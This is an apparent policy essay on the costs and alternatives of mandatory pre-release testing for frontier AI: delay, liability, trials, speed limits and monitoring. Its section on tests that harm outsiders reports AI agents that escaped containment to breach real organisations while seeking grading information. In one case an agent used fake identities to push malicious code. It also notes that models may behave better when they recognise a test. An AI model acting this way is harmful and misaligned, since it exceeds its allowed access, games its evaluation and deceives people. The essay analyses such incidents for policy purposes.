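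Favouritism can cancel the benefit of a good test. Suppose half of all models come from companies the government likes. If the regulator ignores flags on those models but follows the test results for the rest, average welfare before costs is 5.55, and about half the test's benefit is lost. If it follows the results for favoured companies but blocks every model from the others, the average is 3.55, which is lower than the 4 from having no rule. Developers would also learn that spending on lobbying helps them more than spending on safety.

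The case for some secrecy is that it protects the public. Semafor's columnist argues that early access to new models gives the government a head start on their offensive and defensive cyber capabilities, which it would want to keep private anyway. A detailed account of what a model can break into would show a hostile state what to attack. Secrecy also makes it harder for developers to train models just to pass the tests.

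These are good reasons to hide test questions, methods of attack and some results, but much weaker reasons to hide which models the framework covers, who the trusted partners are, or how the government reaches a decision. Londoño accepts that officials should keep some details classified, and wants narrow restrictions instead of a secret process. A secret test can still stop a dangerous model, so he goes too far when he says that a framework that raises more questions than it answers is worse than none. But unless the government publishes its criteria, the public can't tell whether this framework would stop a dangerous model.

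Even a general criterion might reveal something useful to an enemy, such as which kinds of equipment the government can't yet defend. In such cases, reviewers with security clearances could compare the test results with the decisions and publish only whether the regulator treated companies with similar results alike.

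## What a mandate costs

The sixth premise in the case for a mandate is that the gain from testing exceeds its cost. In the running example, better decisions are worth 3.1 per model, while testing, delay and administration together cost 1, which is only a round number. Published figures suggest that testers, computers and officials account for a small part of the cost. Delay can cost much more, depending on how long people use a model before something better replaces it. Nobody has measured how a mandate would affect competition or how much harm the tests themselves would do, but in 2026 several AI models attacked real organisations during testing.

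### Testers, computers and officials

Brundage and colleagues estimate, "with very high uncertainty", that an outside audit at the first and least demanding of their four levels would cost $300,000 to $600,000. An audit at the second level might cost $1 million or more. The two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year.

Suppose that releasing a safe model, which is worth 10 in the running example, is worth $1 billion to the public. Then 1 unit is $100 million, so a $1 million audit costs 0.01 and $10 million of testing per model costs 0.1. That testing would use up the whole 1 only if a safe release were worth $100 million, which is roughly what *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) gives as the cost of training a model with 10²⁶ operations.

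The computing for short tests is cheap. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents, spent about $40,000 to run nine models through 21,730 attempts at tasks. Running every attempt eight times to measure the agents' reliability would cost about $320,000. In tests with the security firm Irregular, AISI found that an attempt cost less than $1 on easy challenges and close to $100 on a few of the hardest.

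Testing AI on long tasks costs far more than testing it on short ones. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports that a task that takes a human expert an hour uses millions of tokens, while a task that takes a week uses billions. If the cost of an attempt rose from $5 to $5,000, ten attempts at each of 20 tasks would cost $1 million. Falling prices per token may not help much, because newer models use more tokens. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the average cost of running one well-known coding test had stayed roughly constant, and that some models cost thousands of dollars to test.

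A tester can save money by capping the computing budget, but a low cap can hide a dangerous ability. AISI warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", in a briefing summarised in MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). Testers can save more safely if they stop repeating a task once its result is precise enough and spend the money on tasks whose results are still uncertain. AISI has published a tool that does this.

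Expert time probably costs more than computing for many tests. AISI spent thousands of hours building its first sets of tests. At $200 an hour, 10,000 hours would cost $2 million, though testers can use the same set on many models. The cost of trials with human volunteers is harder to spread over several models. The biology trial described earlier, with about 430 people in each of two groups, would cost about $4.3 million if each volunteer required $5,000 in pay and laboratory time.

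The state's own costs depend on what it asks officials to do. California's governor proposed ten posts and about $2.8 million for 2026–27 to run SB 53, according to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). That money would pay for receiving reports and enforcing the law, not for testing models. An earlier version of the bill would also have required developers to hire auditors every year from 2030. The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025) put the Justice Department's costs under that version at about $2 million a year.

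A regulator that has to judge models needs a much larger budget. The California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) examined a proposed ballot measure to create a state commission that could, in limited circumstances, delay an increase in an AI system's capabilities. The office expected the commission to cost tens of millions of dollars a year, with fees on the companies covering most of it.

European estimates are less useful here. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites two, which put the cost of complying with the AI Act at up to €400,000 for some systems, or up to 17% of development costs. Both include the cost of meeting the Act's other requirements as well as testing, and the Act regulates many systems far smaller than frontier models. The two estimates also can't both describe a frontier model, because 17% of a $100 million training run is $17 million, far more than €400,000.

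Developers large enough to trigger California's heavier duties can afford the tests. If tests and audits cost $3 million, a developer at the threshold of $500 million in annual revenue would spend 0.6% of its revenue on them, and one with $5 billion would spend 0.06%.

### Delay

The welfare lost to delay depends on how long people would use a model. If they would use it for a year, a 30-day wait removes one twelfth of its value. With the running example's test, welfare before costs is 7.1 per model, so the wait removes 0.59. If people would use the model for only three months, the same wait removes a third of 7.1, or 2.37, which is most of the 3.1 gained from testing. If they would use it for less than about ten weeks, the wait removes more welfare than testing adds. These figures assume that a model's benefits and harms build up evenly over its life.

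Some models do get replaced quickly. OpenAI made GPT-5.6 Sol public on 9 July 2026 and released GPT-6 Astra eight weeks later, on 3 September. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) used Sol for its earliest runs and then moved most of its work to Astra and a Claude model. Users with less demanding work may keep a model for much longer.

However, people can go on using the older model while they wait, so they lose only the difference between the two.

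| Useful life of the new model | Cost of a 30-day wait with nothing else to use | If the older model is half as good | If the older model is 80% as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| 6 months | 1.18 | 0.59 | 0.24 |
| 3 months | 2.37 | 1.18 | 0.47 |
| 8 weeks | 3.80 | 1.90 | 0.76 |

In the last two columns, the example's 10 is the full value of using a safe new model. If the 10 instead means the improvement over the older model, it already includes the correction, and the first column of costs applies.

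The older model may be nearly as good as the new one for some work, such as drafting letters. It may be a poor substitute when the task is finding security flaws, since GPT-6 Astra took over AISI's hardest practice network in every completed run and Sol never did.

Legislators also decide how long the wait is. The 90-day review in the earlier plan for the American executive order would have taken up nearly all of a model's three-month life. Europe's rules impose no wait, although the tests themselves take time.

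A review may delay release by less than its full length, because it can run while the developer prepares its product and its customers for launch. TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* (2026) notes that companies plan launches months in advance. If a 30-day review overlaps with 20 days of this preparation, it delays release by only 10 days. For this to work, the developer has to hand over a nearly finished model, and the testers must check that later changes didn't make it more dangerous.

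Drug regulation shows how much a faster review can be worth. In 1992 Congress let the Food and Drug Administration charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and the agency accepted deadlines in return. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson et al., 2008) estimates that faster access to drugs saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons caused the loss of at most about 56,000. Even the lowest estimate of the years saved is two and a half times the highest estimate of the years lost.

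The case for short reviews is weaker for AI than for drugs, because a patient may have no other treatment, while most people waiting for a new AI model already have an older one. An unsafe drug also mainly harms the people who take it, which limits the damage, whereas an unsafe model could help someone start a pandemic. The agency became faster by hiring reviewers, and that lesson applies better to AI. If a mandate doesn't pay for enough testers, developers will have to wait, and the delay could easily cost more than the extra staff.

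### Who can afford the rules

Fixed costs weigh most on small firms. A $3 million cost is 0.6% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, but 15% for one with $20 million. Legislators use revenue thresholds to avoid this. Under California's law, a company that reaches the compute threshold but not the revenue threshold must still report critical safety incidents, but it doesn't need a safety framework and can publish a shorter transparency report, as the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) explains. The Secure AI Project, a sponsor of the bill, argued that it would place no burden on smaller companies and require little of large ones beyond what they already did. Business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, still opposed it.

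Testing costs are also a minor obstacle to building a frontier model. Fewer than ten developers appeared to have trained a model with more than 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations by early 2025, according to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) cites projections of $1 billion to $3 billion per model by late 2027, and puts the capital cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at nearly $40 billion. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection similarly judged the duties in SB 1047, a stricter bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, "not onerous", partly because they fell only on models that cost more than $100 million in computing to train.

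Delay may hurt a smaller competitor more than fees do. A company with many products can sell the others while it waits, but a start-up with one product has to pay its staff and rent computers with no income. Trevor Horwitz, a security executive whom TechTarget interviewed, expects established developers to absorb review periods more easily for this reason. An exemption can also put a small developer at a disadvantage if customers come to treat a government review as a mark of quality. The developer might then volunteer for a review that the law doesn't require. Every exemption leaves some models untested, and a start-up with hardly any revenue may have a model as dangerous as a large company's.

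Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, may have less income to pay for tests because other companies can sell access to the same models. A government can test these models without the developer's help, but only after release. AISI and CAISI did this with Moonshot's Kimi K3 and found it weaker at cyberattacks than the leading closed American models.

Closed models may not keep their lead over open ones for long. In 2026 AISI found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Suppose a regulator blocks a closed model that people would have used for a year, and an equally capable open model that the rule doesn't cover appears after six months. The block then prevents only half the harm and loses only half the benefit,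 so the test's value falls from 3.1 to 1.55. That exceeds a cost of 1 by only 0.55.

A government could also apply its rule to foreign open models. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* warns that mandatory American testing could severely restrict cheap Chinese models or keep them out of the country. Law-abiding businesses would lose a low-cost option, while criminals could still use copies of the weights. The rule would do more good if it led foreign developers to test their models before publishing them, which they might do to keep access to a large market.

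These effects give large developers a commercial reason to support a mandate. In June 2026 OpenAI called for compulsory testing by CAISI before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers. The Decoder wrote that OpenAI was probably motivated by both genuine concern about safety and business interests, since mandatory reviews would favour large, well-funded companies.

The details of a proposal are better evidence of a company's motives than its stated reasons. Whistleblower protection does little to keep out rivals and exposes the company itself to complaints, so it counts somewhat in OpenAI's favour. A request to extend expensive reviews to small developers with weak models would count against a company. Many proposals are consistent with both concern for safety and a wish to keep out rivals, because a careful company that already tests its models also gains when its rivals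 have to test theirs. In Laufer and colleagues' model of the supply chain, companies can profit from a rule that makes their products safer. A legislator can therefore accept a large developer's help while checking who would bear the cost of each clause.

### More people with access to unreleased models

Outside testing creates another place from which a model could be stolen. Charnock and colleagues point out that most evaluators have not had access to developers' live internal systems, which makes it hard for them to judge internal safeguards. Giving them that access would improve their tests but would also increase what an intruder could steal from them.

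Attackers targeted METR twice in 2026. According to METR (2026), thieves stole a credential for public models in March and used about $600,000 worth of computing credits over three weeks. The models' developer had given METR the credits for free, and METR's staff expected heavy usage during tests, so they missed the theft. In May a group that may have wanted access to frontier models searched METR's public systems for weaknesses. METR had accidentally left some unpublished data exposed during the same period, including output from non-public models, but it found no evidence that the attackers took any of it.

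METR responded by hiring a head of security, separating its public services from its internal systems, and adding spending alerts and closer monitoring. METR is well regarded and already had strict controls on sensitive data, so a mandate that brings in less experienced testers could lead to worse security problems.

To estimate this risk in the running example, suppose each outside tester has a 2% chance of letting a thief get full use of the model. A leak matters most for the 8 in 100 models that are dangerous and that the regulator would have blocked. If a leak does as much harm as a release, each tester adds 0.02 × 0.08 × 50 = 0.08 to the expected harm per model, and five testers add almost 0.4. A stolen credential should do less harm because the developer can cancel it, but the developer can't cancel a stolen copy of the weights. Testers should therefore use the model on the developer's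 computers when the test allows it.

### When a test harms somebody outside it

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cyber evaluation broke into the production systems of Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents in parallel. *Mean Field Games as a Tool for AI Safety* (Graber, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a shared channel and 684 of those joined the attack. Most of the agents that joined at the attack's peak were looking for information about how OpenAI would score their answers. The attack did not improve their scores, because OpenAI's scoring program did not make the check they had anticipated.

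The design of the test contributed to this. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and those made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. In a joint investigation that Graber draws on, METR and Redwood Research concluded that an impossible task leads agents to search widely for ways to cheat. In August, Axios reported that OpenAI had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks.

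Anthropic then found that its own tests had caused similar trouble. On 30 July it disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, the earliest in April, Anadolu Agency reported. At the end of August, Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training for several weeks. Such accidents can therefore also interrupt the tests that a mandate is supposed to ensure.

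In the third case, the tester was a government body, AISI. Its *Incident Report* explains that it was running cyber tests with access to the open internet and some of the models' safety filters off. AISI's technical report, quoted by Willison (2026), describes sustained activity by AI agents against real people and organisations from 25 to 28 July. The agents took 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*.

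In the most serious incident, Mythos 5 used fake identities to press a volunteer software maintainer to accept malicious code. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the volunteer refused and that AISI found no evidence of harm to anyone. CIR Magazine's *AI agents cross test boundaries in govt assessment* adds that AISI contained the incident within about an hour. By then the agents had been active for days. On 1 October AISI described security changes to its evaluations and the work that remained, and later that month it published an inquiry into why Mythos 5 behaved this way.

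Country News' *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches* concluded that safeguards for testing agents were lax. That criticism seems fair, but these accidents are weaker evidence against a mandate than they look, because OpenAI and Anthropic were running their own tests and no law had required AISI's. An accident counts as a cost of a mandate only if it happens in a test that the mandate added. The accidents also exposed tendencies that might otherwise have first appeared when customers were using the agents and nobody was watching for them.

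The risk grows with the number of tests. At AISI's rate of 10 in 122, ten runs have about a 57% chance of including at least one that reaches outside the test. If better containment cut that rate by nine-tenths, a mandate that multiplied testing tenfold would bring the overall risk back to about the same level. Most of these actions may do no damage, as at AISI, but 122 harmless runs are too few to rule out a rate of serious harm as high as 3%. The rate will also vary with the kind of test, and a multiple-choice biology exam poses almost no risk of this sort.

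### What containment can do

The simplest standard is to keep a model under test off the open internet unless the test requires it. That would have prevented the actions at AISI, which had deliberately given the model internet access. Earlier in July, AISI had published an exercise in which it searched its research platform for configuration mistakes, but such a search can't help when the access is intentional.

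Isolation is less dependable against a model that is good at breaking out. OpenAI's agents were supposed to be in a closed environment when they reached the internet. As models get better at the attacks that cyber tests measure, the isolation has to improve too. Testers also need people or programs that watch outgoing traffic during the test and can stop it at once. They could also remove tasks that no one can solve by the intended route, and search old records for incidents they missed. By the end of August, METR had done an initial search of its own evaluations and found no sign that an agent had attacked an outsider.

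Containment can also make a test less sensitive. A sealed environment looks less like the real world, so a model may recognise the test more easily and behave better than it would with customers. In the running example, each fall of 0.1 in sensitivity lowers welfare by 0.5 per model, so a containment standard that reduces sensitivity by 0.1 has to prevent more than 0.5 of expected harm per model to be worth having. Sealing a practice network does little to weaken a test of whether a model can break into it, but realism matters more when testing whether a model stays within its instructions. Testers could use imitation websites and people who know they are taking part, though a good imitation takes time to build.

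### Adding the parts

The table gives the costs in the example's units, again assuming a safe release is worth $1 billion. It spreads the government's costs over ten models a year, and its high case includes a commission costing $50 million.

| Part of the cost | Low case | High case | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and audits | 0.01 | 0.10 | Measured computing costs; rough estimates for audits |
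| Government staff | Under 0.01 | 0.05 | Official budget estimates |
| Delay | 0 | 2.37 | Calculated from an assumed wait and useful life |
| Weaker competition | Unknown | Unknown | No measurement |
| Leaks and accidents | Unknown | Unknown | Incidents, but no estimate of their cost |

In the low case, almost the whole gain of 3.1 remains to offset the two unknown costs. In the high case, only about 0.6 remains, which is $60 million per model. If the mandate did not harm competition, it would still be worth having in the high case as long as its tests caused a billion-dollar accident less than once in about 17 models. In the low case, the limit would be about one in three models. Delay accounts for nearly all the difference between the two cases, so a legislature can keep much more of the gain to offset the unknown costs by shortening the wait than by spending less on tests.

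## Limited release, liability and taxes as alternatives

A testing mandate can do more good than harm and still be the wrong policy if a less burdensome alternative works as well. The seventh premise in the case for a mandate is that no such alternative exists. One candidate is limited release, in which a developer gives a model to a small group first and widens access as evidence comes in. Governments could also make developers pay for harm through lawsuits or taxes, cap how fast they expand a model's use, or monitor models for problems after release.

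### Learning from a small release

Suppose the developer in the running example gives each new model to 10% of its eventual users, and this trial always reveals whether the model is dangerous. The developer then releases safe models to everyone, and they yield the full benefit of 10. It doesn't release dangerous models more widely, so they do a tenth of their full harm, or 5. Average welfare is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5 = 8.5, which is higher than the 7.1 from the laboratory test before costs.

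If one user can do all the damage, for instance by releasing a pathogen, a trial of a dangerous model does the full 50 in harm before the regulator can act on what it learns. Welfare is then 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, the same as releasing every model untested.

Many dangers fall between these extremes. The table also shows what happens if the regulator blocks every model the laboratory test flags and puts the rest through a trial.

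| Share of the full harm done during the trial | Trial only | Laboratory test only | Test, then trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.5 | 7.1 | 8.0 |
| 25% | 7.75 | 7.1 | 7.85 |
| 38% | 7.1 | 7.1 | 7.7 |
| 50% | 6.5 | 7.1 | 7.6 |
| 100% | 4.0 | 7.1 | 7.1 |

These figures leave out the cost of testing and delay. If the laboratory test costs 1, adding it to a trial is worthwhile only when the trial would cause more than about 48% of the full harm. A trial alone may therefore be enough for errors in medical summaries, which grow with the number of patients, but it can't replace the test when the danger is a pandemic.

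The 8.5 figure overstates the trial's benefit because it leaves out the delay for the other 90% of users. If people would use the model for a year and the trial lasts a month, the delay lowers welfare by about 0.7, to 7.8. A trial can also miss some dangerous models, which are then released to everyone. It has to catch at least 69% of them to match the laboratory test.

Limited releases are particularly likely to miss misuse. If one person in 100,000 would use a model for an attack, a trial with 10,000 randomly chosen people has less than a 10% chance of including an attacker. A developer that picks trustworthy organisations excludes attackers on purpose, so its trial may reveal accidents and misbehaviour by the model itself but will show little about what criminals would do.

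The developer also has to be able to stop the release during a trial. The 8.5 figure still holds if the first 10% of users suffer permanent damage, as long as the other 90% escape it. A small release of a model's weights may soon become a full one, so the developer of an open model has to run the trial on its own computers before publishing the weights.

### Why developers choose the wrong trial

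Guerreiro and colleagues' model of a self-interested developer helped explain why companies test at all. A new version, published in May 2026, shows how the trial a developer would choose differs from the best one for the public.

In the model, each extra trial user adds less information than the one before. Suppose a society has 10,000 households, and the chance that a trial reveals the harm is the square root of the share of households taking part. A trial with 100 households then has a 10% chance of revealing the harm, one with 2,500 has a 50% chance, and one with all 10,000 is certain to reveal it.

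The developer skips many trials that the public would want. If it suffers only as much as one household in a society of 1,000 households, it releases to everyone at once unless the expected harm is at least about 1,000 times the level at which a trial becomes worthwhile for the public.

When a developer does run a trial, it makes the group too large. The best size depends on the ratio of the later gain per household from the information to the net loss per trial user now. If that ratio is 0.6, the best trial in the society of 10,000 has 900 households. A developer that ignores most of the harm and expects good news might put the ratio at 1.2 and would choose 3,600, because doubling the ratio quadruples the trial size.

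### Making the developer pay

In principle, making the developer pay for the damage corrects both mistakes. Suppose the developer in the running example collects the full benefit of 10 from a safe model, and must and can pay the full 50 for a dangerous one. It then expects to earn 4 from an untested model and 6.1 with the laboratory test, after paying 1 for the test. These are the same figures as for the public, so the developer buys the test without a mandate. Similarly, Guerreiro and colleagues prove that for trials, a tax equal to the harm that occurs leads to the best decisions, provided that the developer and society agree about the risks.

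Developers and the public often disagree about the risk. The optimistic developer from the earlier example, which puts the chance of danger at 2%, expects to earn 8.8 from releasing an untested model. It would release the model unless the potential harm exceeded 490, while the public's limit is 90. Having to pay for harm later has little effect on a developer that doesn't expect to cause any.

Liability has even less effect on a company that can't pay. Even a developer that agrees with the regulator about the danger has a reason to test only if it expects to bear about 48% of the harm, or about $2.4 billion at $100 million per unit of harm. Victims would also have to prove in court which model harmed them. If they could do so less than 48% of the time, the developer would skip the test even if it could pay in full.

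Compulsory insurance, which AI Frontiers proposed as an alternative to private verifiers, would make developers pay a premium now instead of an uncertain bill later. An insurer that put the danger at 10% and covered all the harm would charge about 5 for an untested model, before its own costs, but only 1.2 for one that had passed the laboratory test. Even the optimistic developer would then choose to test, since it would expect to earn about 6.8 with the test and 4.8 without. But insurers may not be willing to sell this coverage. Guerreiro and colleagues point to recent efforts by major insurers to exclude AI-related liabilities from corporate policies.

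A government could tax the release of a model according to the harm it is expected to cause. Because the company would pay at release, the tax would work even if the company later went bankrupt. The government could also set a lower rate for models that pass a test. Such a tax might replace the legal duty to test, but the government would still need test results to tell which models qualify for the lower rate.

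Taxes are worse at getting the size of a trial right. An optimistic developer expects the trial to clear its product, so it values the trial more than the regulator does and will pay the tax on too many users. The regulator could correct for this if it knew what the developer believed, but developers have a reason to claim to be pessimistic, because they would then pay less. A single rate that suits the average developer is wrong for most developers.

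### Letting the regulator set the size

Guerreiro and colleagues find that a simple rule avoids this problem. The regulator first decides whether a system can be released to everyone or needs a trial, and caps the number of users in any trial. After the trial, it either permits full release or orders the system withdrawn. Developers in the model always want at least as many users as the regulator does, so they fill the trial to the limit, and the regulator gets the trial it wants without knowing their private beliefs. The rule still works when developers can't pay for all the harm.

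The result is optimal given the regulator's estimate of the danger. If that estimate is far too high, the regulator will require trials that are too small and withdrawals that are unnecessary. The model also treats the AI system as fixed. In a 2024 version, where the developer also chose how innovative to make its system, Guerreiro and colleagues found that trials and approval no longer guaranteed an efficient outcome.

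A trial also cannot help if release is irreversible. The best policy in the model is then to allow systems whose expected benefit exceeds their expected harm and forbid the rest. In the running example, that means releasing everything, for a welfare of 4, unless a laboratory test can provide the missing information before release.

This work sometimes gives a reason to prefer trials to laboratory tests, but it doesn't support less regulation. The regulator in the model can cap a developer's users and order a product off the market. Those powers are stronger than any in the American state laws. More than 50 financial regulators already have similar schemes, called "sandboxes", in which firms try new products on a limited number of customers.

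### Learning by waiting

People learn about a technology by using it in a small release, which economists call learning by doing. They can also learn by waiting. Even if nobody expands a model's use, researchers may find new flaws in it, or a side effect may appear after a year.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) study a case in which all learning comes from waiting. Each sector of an economy can keep an old technology or adopt a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster, and if it does, some sectors won't be able to switch back. Each year without a disaster lowers the chance that one is coming. If that chance starts at 10%, and a disaster would take an average of two years to arrive if one were coming, the chance falls to 6.3% after one quiet year, 3.9% after two and 0.9% after five.

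A sector should adopt a technology when the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with it after a disaster. Adoption should therefore begin in the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage, and speed up once a disaster looks unlikely. Companies left to themselves adopt too fast, and sometimes in the wrong order, because the most harmful use may also be profitable.

In the model, it may be best to adopt a technology more slowly if it improves faster, because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. If its long-run benefits are huge, a short delay also loses only a small part of them. This conclusion applies when the potential damage is large, and it assumes that learning is just as fast when few people use the technology. Guerreiro and colleagues cite work by Joshua Gans in which people learn only through use. In that case, faster adoption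 can be right if it is reversible.

A tax can restore the best path of adoption if its rate differs by sector. A uniform tax helps, but *Regulating Transformative Technologies* concludes that it generally isn't enough. Where sector-specific rates are impractical, a government can still do some good by banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen. For AI, that might mean allowing a model in offices well before allowing it to run a power grid.

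### Speed limits

*Technology Speed Limits*, by the MIT economists Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), models a company that decides in each period how far to scale up a technology. "Scale" can mean the number of users or the level of development. The regulator sets a cap for each period and adjusts it using both kinds of learning, as evidence comes in from wider use or from the passage of time. The company pays no tax below the cap and is forbidden to scale beyond it.

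In the running example, a regulator might allow 1% of users in the first month, 10% in the second and everyone in the third, stopping if it finds a danger. Suppose each stage reveals half of the dangerous models that remain. A single trial at 10% would then yield 6.25, ignoring losses from delay. Adding the 1% stage raises that to 7.6, because half of the dangerous models never reach more than 1% of users. This assumes that 1% of users reveal as much as 10% do, which is least likely for rare harms.

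Koh and Sanguanmoo's main theorem concerns a regulator that doesn't know what the company knows, how it will learn, or exactly what it wants. They prove that no policy has a better worst case across these possibilities than the adjustable cap.

The argument is roughly that no policy can guarantee a better outcome than the regulator would get by running the company itself, because the company may know nothing that the regulator doesn't. The cap follows the path the regulator would choose if it ran the company. A company that knows more may go slower than the cap allows. It gains more from the technology than the public does, or suffers less from its harms, so any news bad enough to make it slow down is also a good reason for the public to want it slower. The company's private knowledge can therefore only make the outcome better than the guaranteed one.

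A regulator may announce a policy and later prefer to change it. A second theorem shows that, among the policies with the best worst-case outcome, the adjustable cap is the only one the regulator never has reason to abandon.

These theorems rest on several assumptions:

- The technology is either beneficial at every scale or harmful at every scale.
- The company can't undo scaling.
- The company knows at least as much as the regulator and is keener to expand.
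- One company decides, so no rival overtakes it.

The last of these matters most for frontier AI, where developers race each other. The theorem also ranks policies by their worst case, so a policy with a weaker guarantee could do better on average. The theorem doesn't specify how a regulator should measure scale or what the cap should be.

*Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) shows that a tax can have a terrible worst case, in which a developer becomes just optimistic enough to continue. Suppose a tax makes a developer bear 10 of the 50 units of harm. The developer will continue as long as it puts the chance of danger below one in two, though the public would want it to stop above one in six. If each month without signs of danger lowers the estimate slightly, from 45% to 43% and then 41%, the developer will continue for a long time while the public would rather it stopped.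 A hard limit prevents this, but a tax proportional to the amount of development may not.

Koh and Sanguanmoo don't argue that governments should impose a speed limit now. They call the 2023 open letter for a pause on giant AI experiments premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and scaling had taught people a great deal. Their paper is from June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

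### How long to test: evidence from heart stents

These models don't show how much testing before release is best in practice. Grennan and Town (2020), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, measured this for coronary stents, the mesh tubes that hold open a narrowed artery. Between 2004 and 2013, both Europe and the United States required evidence that a stent was safe, but the American regulator also required evidence that it worked well, which usually meant a large randomised trial.

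| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Stents on the market, on average | 11 | 39 |
| Share with a published trial before entry | 86% | 20% |
| Patients in those trials (median) | 1,313 | 280 |
| Total length of those trials (median) | 28 months | 19 months |

European doctors had more stents to choose from but knew less about them. They also got new stents earlier, by 10 months on average for those that eventually reached America.

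Grennan and Town measured the value of that missing knowledge by comparing stents on sale in Europe that were still in American trials with others that were not. The quality of both groups was similarly uncertain at first. As the trials went on, European hospitals' use of the stents being tested rose and became steadier. Their use of the other stents did neither, which suggests that doctors were learning from the trials.

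Grennan and Town then estimated that more testing would raise European welfare from stents by 3% to 7%, and that the best trials would be at least 16 to 17 months longer than Europe required. They could not statistically distinguish American policy from the best policy. The estimate is sensitive to the method, since an earlier version of *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* put Europe's possible gain at 20%.

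The finding about ordinary use matters more for limited release. Doctors in Europe implanted these stents for years and learned practically nothing about which were better, because nobody systematically tracked how patients with each stent fared. If learning after approval could match a clinical trial at no extra cost, welfare would rise by 15% to 18%, far more than from longer trials alone. A limited release therefore needs someone to record its effects. AI developers have an advantage because they can log how people use a model on their servers, but they may never hear about a fraud victim or a failed experiment in someone's garage.

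The figures don't carry over to AI. Many frontier models would be replaced before an extra 16 months of testing ended. The study also compares two levels of effectiveness testing, so it doesn't measure the value of safety testing. And unlike a bad stent, which harms only the patient who has it, a bad AI model could harm people who don't use it. The study's general finding that the best trial is longer when existing products are good may apply more widely.

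### Watching models after release

Some harms can't appear in any test before release. In *The Watchtower Imperative*, Williams and Scurrell (2026) give the example of a teenager who becomes dependent on an AI companion over many months. They find that few organisations are looking for such harms. According to research they cite, only 9% of AI-based health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration have a plan for surveillance after release.

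The best-known count of AI incidents, in Stanford University's AI Index, rose from 149 in 2023 to 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. Williams and Scurrell consider these counts severe underestimates, since companies have commercial reasons to keep quiet and laws require them to report only serious cases. The trend is also hard to interpret without knowing how many people used AI. If the number of users doubled each year, incidents per user fell. A regulator therefore needs to know how many people used a system as well as how many it harmed.

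Monitoring limits the damage from dangerous models that the laboratory test misses. If it leads to a withdrawal after half the harm has occurred, it raises welfare from 4 to 6.5 without the test, but only from 7.1 to 7.6 with it, because fewer dangerous models are left to catch. The benefits of monitoring and testing therefore overlap when they cover the same danger, and the two add most to each other when they cover different ones. For example, testing can cover bioweapons, which need to be caught before they cause harm, while monitoring covers dependency that develops too slowly for a laboratory to see.

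A duty to report incidents also improves later tests, because testers can turn each reported failure into a new task, as AISI did for GPT-6 Astra.

### The restricted releases of 2026

When Guerreiro and colleagues first presented their work, many people found it implausible that a company would limit a release to learn about risks to society. Anthropic then did something close to that with its restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview, called Project Glasswing. The researchers regard this release as exactly the kind of trial their model describes.

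The comparison fits only partly, because Anthropic chose participants it trusted. The release also gave defenders time to find and fix weaknesses in their software, which the economic model leaves out. If those repairs halved the harm from a dangerous release, the welfare from releasing everything would rise from 4 to 6.5, even if the trial taught Anthropic nothing. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that their result still holds when slower scaling allows time for such repairs.

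The limited release of Mythos to trusted users did not prevent the trouble over Fable 5 in June, because Anthropic could learn little from it about the safeguards on the public version.

OpenAI restricted part of a model instead. Axios reported in September 2026 that only a small group of testers would get GPT-6 Astra's full cyber capabilities. OpenAI says the version sold to the public refuses advanced cyber requests. This approach can be worthwhile. Suppose a model's ordinary functions provide nine-tenths of its benefit and its cyber functions do all the harm. Releasing every model without the cyber functions yields 9, as much as a perfect test would. If attackers get past the refusals often enough to do a fifth of the harm, the yield falls to 8.

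Nobody has published a measurement of how much harm either restriction prevented, and neither case has a comparison group. The absence of a catastrophe would be weak evidence that the restrictions worked, since most models in the running example are safe anyway. Both companies also chose their own limits and could have lifted them when a competitor caught up.

Both companies decided what to restrict after testing their models, so neither used limited release in place of testing. A developer that had run no tests would not have known which model to hold back or which functions to switch off.

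## Paying for tests instead of requiring them

Governments can also get more testing by paying for it. Britain has relied on publicly funded testing since 2023, and the US government runs a smaller testing centre. Both depend on developers' consent. Public money can fund research on better tests or a state testing body, subsidise third-party evaluators, or reward people who find faults. Each option addresses different premises in the case for a mandate.

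| What the money buys | Premises it helps | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Research on better tests | Tests are informative | Nobody has to use the tests |
| A state testing body | Tests are informative; results reach the regulator undistorted; the regulator decides better | Developers can refuse access |
| Subsidies for third-party evaluators | Developers test too little unprompted | May replace money developers would have spent |
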